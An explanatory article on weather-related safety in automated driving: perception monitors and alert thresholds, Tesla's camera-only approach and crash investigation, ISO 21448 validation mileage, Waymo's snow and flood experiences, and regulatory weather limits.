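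Results are weaker in real weather. On the Seeing Through Fog dataset, the monitor scored 69 per cent for heavy snow, 77 for dense fog and 79 for heavy rain. Adding simulated weather to its training data raised these scores to 72, 82 and 87.

None of these tests included low sun or dust, two of the three conditions in the Tesla crashes. A separate test used uniformly brightened images, and the monitor did no better than chance at the three mildest of five levels. Uniform brightening is not the same as glare, but the result is a reason to test glare separately.

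Becker and colleagues also found that the corruptions their monitor recognised most easily tended to lower a detector's accuracy most (rank correlation 0.85). They caution that the score *S* is not a calibrated prediction of failure. Anyone using it in a car would still need to establish how high *S* can rise before the detector starts to miss vehicles.

### Late warnings against false alarms

Every threshold is a compromise. A low one catches degradation early but raises false alarms in good conditions, while a high one avoids the false alarms but reacts late or not at all. For the manifold monitor, the compromise looks like this:

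| Threshold setting | Result at severity 1 | Result at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 5% of clean images | Misses 26% of corrupted images | Misses 9% |
| Catches 95% of corrupted images | False alarms on 57% of clean images | False alarms on 9% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a camera that takes 12 images a second would produce about 2,160 false alarms in an hour of clear weather. A car could filter these out by waiting for six alarms in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one in 1,600 hours if images were independent. But at severity 1, where the monitor catches 74 per cent of corrupted images, a run of six would take 20 images on average, or 1.7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres. Consecutive images are also similar, so false alarms would come in runs and the filter would work less well than this.

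The driver then needs time to respond. If a driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car takes about 97 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car ahead, the driver needs the alert at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it, so an alert immediately before the crash comes too late.

Frequent false alarms also do harm, because drivers learn to ignore them. This could explain why a manufacturer would make an alert yellow and silent, though Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA has asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of Tesla's detection software, which would show how Tesla balanced false alarms against misses. It has also asked whether updates that reduced unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards.

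A car can make the compromise less severe by responding in stages. Slowing down slightly on weak evidence does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the driver more time if it is real. The car can save the loud warning for stronger evidence.

### The dispute over driving with cameras alone

Musk's technical argument for removing radar is that a second sensor can make the combined system worse. In messages to Electrek, he wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Software that relies on a radar without height measurement will sometimes brake for bridges, but ignoring the radar's readings removes any benefit of having it.

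The evidence on sensor fusion partly supports Musk, since simple ways of combining sensors did worse than a camera alone in dense fog. Better methods improved detection in bad weather, which suggests that the problem lies in how software combines the sensors. Musk conceded to Electrek that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has been available for years. But it overstates his concession when it writes that he admitted radar with vision was safer, because he said the opposite about the radar Tesla was using.

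Tesla also argues that cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car it sells, and that a large fleet records rare events that a small one would never encounter. It has claimed that its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario. Fleet data can be used to train a network to recognise an overturned trailer, and it can supply many examples of fog and glare for training a degradation detector, but it cannot restore contrast that never reached the camera.

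Waymo and other companies that combine cameras, LiDAR and radar argue that the sensors should fail for different reasons. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar. They consider disagreement between sensors useful because the car can use it to detect that one has degraded. When Tesla removed radar, it eliminated conflicts between radar and camera signals but also lost an independent check on its cameras. The extra sensors add cost, and thick snow or mud can still block several at once.

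In a level 2 car, the driver is supposed to provide an independent check on the system. This works when the camera lens is dirty but the windscreen is clear. Fog and low sun impair both the camera and the driver, and a driver who has been told that the car can handle these conditions may not be watching closely.

### What nine crashes can and cannot show

Nine crashes are enough to show that the failure happens on public roads, in conditions drivers regularly meet. NHTSA can also learn from each crash how the failure unfolded. Tesla's finding about the update suggests that the problem is not limited to a single software fault that Tesla has already fixed.

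The crash count does not show how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility. Suppose Teslas had driven 2 billion miles with FSD on, 1 per cent of them in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes would mean one per 222 million miles overall, but one per 2.2 million miles in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would give only the overall rate.

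Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the mileage were known exactly, nine crashes would be consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. Any under-reporting would make the true figure higher.

The count of nine crashes also cannot establish whether FSD is worse than human drivers, who also crash more often in fog, or whether radar would have prevented the crashes. A fair comparison would need similar cars on similar roads in similar visibility. It would also have to count the times when drivers took over, because the nine crashes exclude any that FSD would have caused if an alert driver had not intervened.

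## Weather in safety validation: ISO 21448 and Waymo's winter expansion

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise while every part of a car works as designed, such as when an intact camera and a correctly running network miss a stopped car in fog. The standard calls the system's weakness in fog a functional insufficiency and the fog a triggering condition. Faults such as a broken camera cable fall under an older standard, ISO 26262.

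The standard sets out a process but no permissible number of failures. Each manufacturer has to choose its own target and justify it.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: drizzle too light to affect detection | Area 2: fog that hides a stopped car until it is too close |
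| Unknown | Area 4: an untested kind of mist that would do no harm | Area 3: an untested mixture of spray, low sun and a dirty lens that hides a cyclist |

The aim of ISO 21448 is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can make a known hazard harmless by improving the system or by keeping the car out of that situation. To deal with unknown hazards, they must first find them through road driving, varied simulation and reports from cars in service. The best evidence about hazards not yet found is how often testing still reveals a new kind of problem.

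### Fog on a fast road, step by step

Suppose a driverless car travels at 100 kilometres an hour, and in dense fog its sensors detect a stopped car only from 50 metres away. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Identify the condition.** Sensor physics, test results and crash reports all point to fog. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop, so it would hit the stopped car at about 59 kilometres an hour.
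2. **Estimate harm and exposure.** A crash at that speed can kill, and there is no driver to prevent it. Say fog fills 0.5 per cent of the car's driving, and the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in every 10,000 miles of fog.
3. **Set an acceptance criterion.** The company decides on fewer than one such collision per million fog miles. A million fog miles contain 100 of these encounters, so the car may fail in at most 1 of every 100.
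4. **Test.** Engineers test the known scenario in simulation, on a track and on the road, and look for related ones they had missed.
5. **Improve the system or restrict its use.** Radar might extend the detection range. Alternatively, the car could slow down. With a range of 50 metres it can stop in time from 83 kilometres an hour on a dry road and from 65 on a wet one, where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. The company could also keep the car off fast roads in fog.

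Any change requires retesting, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, a car that slows to 65 on a foggy motorway may be hit from behind by a driver who has not slowed down.

The numbers in the second step are the least reliable. A company can measure stopping distance in an afternoon, but it needs a great deal of foggy driving to learn how often stopped vehicles appear in fog, and the whole calculation depends on that rate.

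### Writing a weather limit, and knowing when the car has crossed it

To restrict use by weather, a company needs precise terms for weather. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), which builds on it, define terms for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Both divide the ODD into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. Environmental conditions include wind, rain and snow; particles such as fog, smoke and dust; and light, including the sun's position and street lighting.

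A shared vocabulary helps because everyday words like "heavy" can mean different things. PAS 1883 classes rain of 15 millimetres an hour as heavy, but in Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensors, heavy rain starts at 25. Neither standard specifies how much rain a given car can safely handle.

Low sun is fairly easy to check against a limit, since a car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location, though it can't calculate whether cloud is blocking the sun. Fog and rain are much harder to check. A roadside visibility meter measures how strongly a small volume of air scatters light, and the air 500 metres further on may be clear or much thicker. A common type of rain gauge records rain in steps of 0.2 millimetres. In rain of 7.6 millimetres an hour, each step takes 95 seconds, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.6 kilometres in that time.

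A car's own sensors measure conditions where it is driving, but their readings can be ambiguous. A shorter LiDAR range, for example, may mean fog or a dirty sensor cover. Waymo describes each of its robotaxis as a mobile weather station that shares its data with the other cars in the city. This should fill some of the gaps between fixed weather stations, but the first car to reach a fog bank still gets no warning from the others. The Michigan shuttle's rule, to stop whenever its wipers had to run continuously, was cruder, but anyone could check it.

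### How many miles of fog are enough

If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, a company has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

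For a limit of one failure per million fog miles, *n* is about 3 million failure-free fog miles. If fog makes up 0.5 per cent of ordinary driving miles, the cars have to drive 600 million miles to collect them. Each failure raises the required mileage.

| Failures seen | Fog miles needed | Total miles, at 0.5% fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 600 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 950 million |
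| 2 | 6.3 million | 1.26 billion |

Waymo, the largest driverless taxi operator in the United States, reported that it had driven 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026 (Waymo, 2026). If 0.5 per cent of those were in fog, that would be 1.35 million miles. Even with no failures in those miles, Waymo could claim only that its failure rate in fog was no more than about 2.2 per million miles.

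The figure of 0.5 per cent also overstates how common dense fog is. Bijelic and colleagues put dense fog at about 0.01 per cent of driving in North America, and at that rate it would take 30 billion miles of driving to collect 3 million in dense fog. Deaths are rarer than the failures in this example, at roughly one per 80 million miles driven in the United States. Showing that a driverless car does no worse than that in fog would take 240 million miles in fog, or 48 billion miles in total if fog makes up 0.5 per cent of driving.

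A company can reduce the total mileage by sending cars to foggy places on foggy days. But 3 million foggy miles on the same roads in one valley contain much less variety than the formula assumes. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, so after a major software update, the company has to argue that the old miles still count.

### What simulation and track tests can add

Testers can make up for the rarity of fog by using a track and counting encounters instead of miles. In the example, the car is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 100 encounters with a stopped vehicle. By the same reasoning as before, 299 successful runs in a row would show this with 95 per cent confidence, and a team with a fog chamber could finish them in weeks. The result holds only for encounters like those on the track, so a test with one dummy car on a straight, level road is little evidence of how the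 car would handle a dark lorry just past a bend.

Simulation can vary the bend, the lorry, the speeds and the fog over millions of runs, but its weakness is the sensor model. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, simulated fog wiped out a LiDAR detector's score for pedestrians at densities that should have left most of the laser echo intact. More runs don't correct an error in the model, so engineers first have to reproduce track runs in the simulator and check that the car detects objects at the same distances. Neither simulation nor track testing is much help with hazards that nobody thought to include, so road miles remain necessary.

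Benchmark scores cannot replace any of this, because they do not convert into failures per mile. Suppose a detector finds a stopped car in 90 per cent of foggy images, and the braking system needs one detection in a particular second. If the misses are scattered at random, the car almost never fails for this reason, but with the same score it fails in 1 of 10 encounters if each miss lasts the whole second. At 100 encounters per million fog miles, that is ten collisions, ten times the limit. The correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found between artificial corruptions and real weather does not give a failure rate either, because it is about how networks rank.

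### Waymo's four steps towards snow

In October 2025, Waymo described how it was preparing its cars for winter. The preparations resemble the SOTIF process, but the description comes entirely from Waymo and includes no test results.

Waymo's first step is to understand the problem. It distinguishes between kinds of falling snow, from a dusting to a whiteout, and between road surfaces, and reports "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The second is to design one system for all cities. Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road, and slows the car and softens its braking when it detects less grip. The third is to validate the system on public roads, on closed courses, where Waymo tests the cars losing traction on ice, and in simulation, which includes events as unusual as heavy snow in New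 Orleans. The last is to expand the service "with clear guidelines" on when the cars will operate in local conditions, though the announcement does not include those guidelines.

The snow mileage is small for a statistical argument. Even 90,000 miles without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures occur less than once in 30,000 miles. Waymo also does not say how many of the miles its software drove without human help. Most of the evidence that its cars can drive safely in snow therefore has to come from closed courses, simulation and experience in other weather, and outsiders cannot check how well that evidence applies to snowy public roads.

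Denver is the first real test with public riders. Waymo (2026) announced in July that driverless cars there would at first carry only employees. Public rides began on 1 September, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). The cars are Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, which has LiDAR, radar, 13 cameras and improved sensor cleaning for snow.

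TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives Denver's average snowfall as about 56 inches a year, compared with under five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served before. Waymo did not tell TNW whether the cars will carry passengers while it snows. It has said only that they come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate. The September opening in Denver is therefore not yet evidence of a driverless service in snow.

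The cars also had little practice in snow in Denver beforehand. Metzger reports that the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century after Waymo arrived. Waymo told Denver7 in a statement that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, including lessons from "routine snowstorms in Minneapolis". This argument is reasonable for recognising a snow-covered car but less convincing for knowing which Denver streets stay icy. Waymo itself told PhillyVoice that it was learning how each city responds to snow, for example through ploughing and road closures. In Waymo's videos, a car in Philadelphia drives along a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street, while cars in New York, Denver and Detroit face harder conditions.

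Detroit may allow a comparison of Waymo's sensors with Tesla's cameras in winter. Waymo announced a service there in 2025 and has been preparing it since (Waymo, 2025). By November 2026, Tesla's camera-only robotaxis were on the same streets, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). A fair comparison would need each company's mileage in snow and the days it kept its cars parked. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) expect that Waymo can overcome the difficulties of snow with more training data and time.

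### The flood recall and the storms of November 2026

Waymo's most serious weather problem of 2026 was flooding. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

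This is a clear SOTIF case because no part failed and the insufficiency was in the decision to continue. The sensors detected the hazard, so a better detector alone would not have prevented the incident.

Waymo's response also followed the order of the standard. On the same day, it narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driverless systems. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development. Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on "additional software safeguards".

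CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that another car was stranded in Atlanta in May after a downpour, and that Waymo then pulled all 3,791 vehicles. But the NHTSA documents show that Waymo had decided on the recall in April, and that the interim remedy restricted where and when the cars drove without withdrawing them. San Antonio did lose its service, which returned for passengers in September. Waymo said it had by then sped up its weather alerts and improved the software's ability to detect floodwater.

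Floods stopped Waymo's cars again two months later, on 18 November. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* says that one blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled in a different part of the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., when the streets were already flooding.

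These stalls do not prove that the April remedy failed, because the recall concerned faster roads. Stopping before deep water is much safer than driving into it. But a stopped car can block an ambulance or strand a passenger in rising water, so whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops.

Waymo next suspended its Bay Area service before the rain arrived, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecast storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Using a forecast avoids having to measure a limit at the roadside, but it also stops service on some days when the cars could have driven safely. Waymo's stated reasons include no threshold for rainfall or water depth, so a passenger or a city official could not use them to predict the next pause.

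### What regulators require on weather

| Rules | What they require on weather | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A level 3 motorway system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down | In force since 2021 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | The company must define the ODD and support it with a safety case | Draft approved by the UN's expert group in January 2026 and sent on for a vote planned for June |
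| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The approved ODD includes environmental limits, and the car must bring itself to a safe state when it reaches them | In force since 2022, for small series |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation specifies the places and circumstances in which a car may drive itself | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| United States | No federal approval of an ODD before launch. NHTSA can act on defects, and states can set permit conditions | In force, and varies by state |

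According to TNW, weather limits are part of a vehicle's approval in Europe but are left to the company's judgement in the United States. This matters to Waymo, which plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027. The difference is easy to overstate, because in Europe the manufacturer also proposes the limits and supplies most of the evidence, though the authority decides whether to accept them. The EU rules do not specify a visibility at which every car must stop.

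In the United States, the rules depend largely on the state. California has required driverless car companies to name conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which their vehicles cannot operate reliably. The state can also restrict a service that is already running. In November 2026 it temporarily barred Waymo from freeways because of incidents at a construction site and a police blockade, which were unrelated to weather. Federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, as with the flood recall and the investigation of Tesla's warnings in poor visibility. FMVSS 127 would set a standard in advance for braking in darkness, but not in fog or snow.

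The EU regulation comes closest to a numerical target, with an indicative overall figure of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Such an average can hide a serious problem in rare weather. If a car spends 0.5 per cent of its hours in fog and is 100 times as dangerous there as the target allows, fog accounts for only half of the permitted deaths, and the car can still meet the target if it does well in clear weather. A separate limit for fog would expose the problem, but showing that a car meets it would again require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, or reliance on simulation and track tests.
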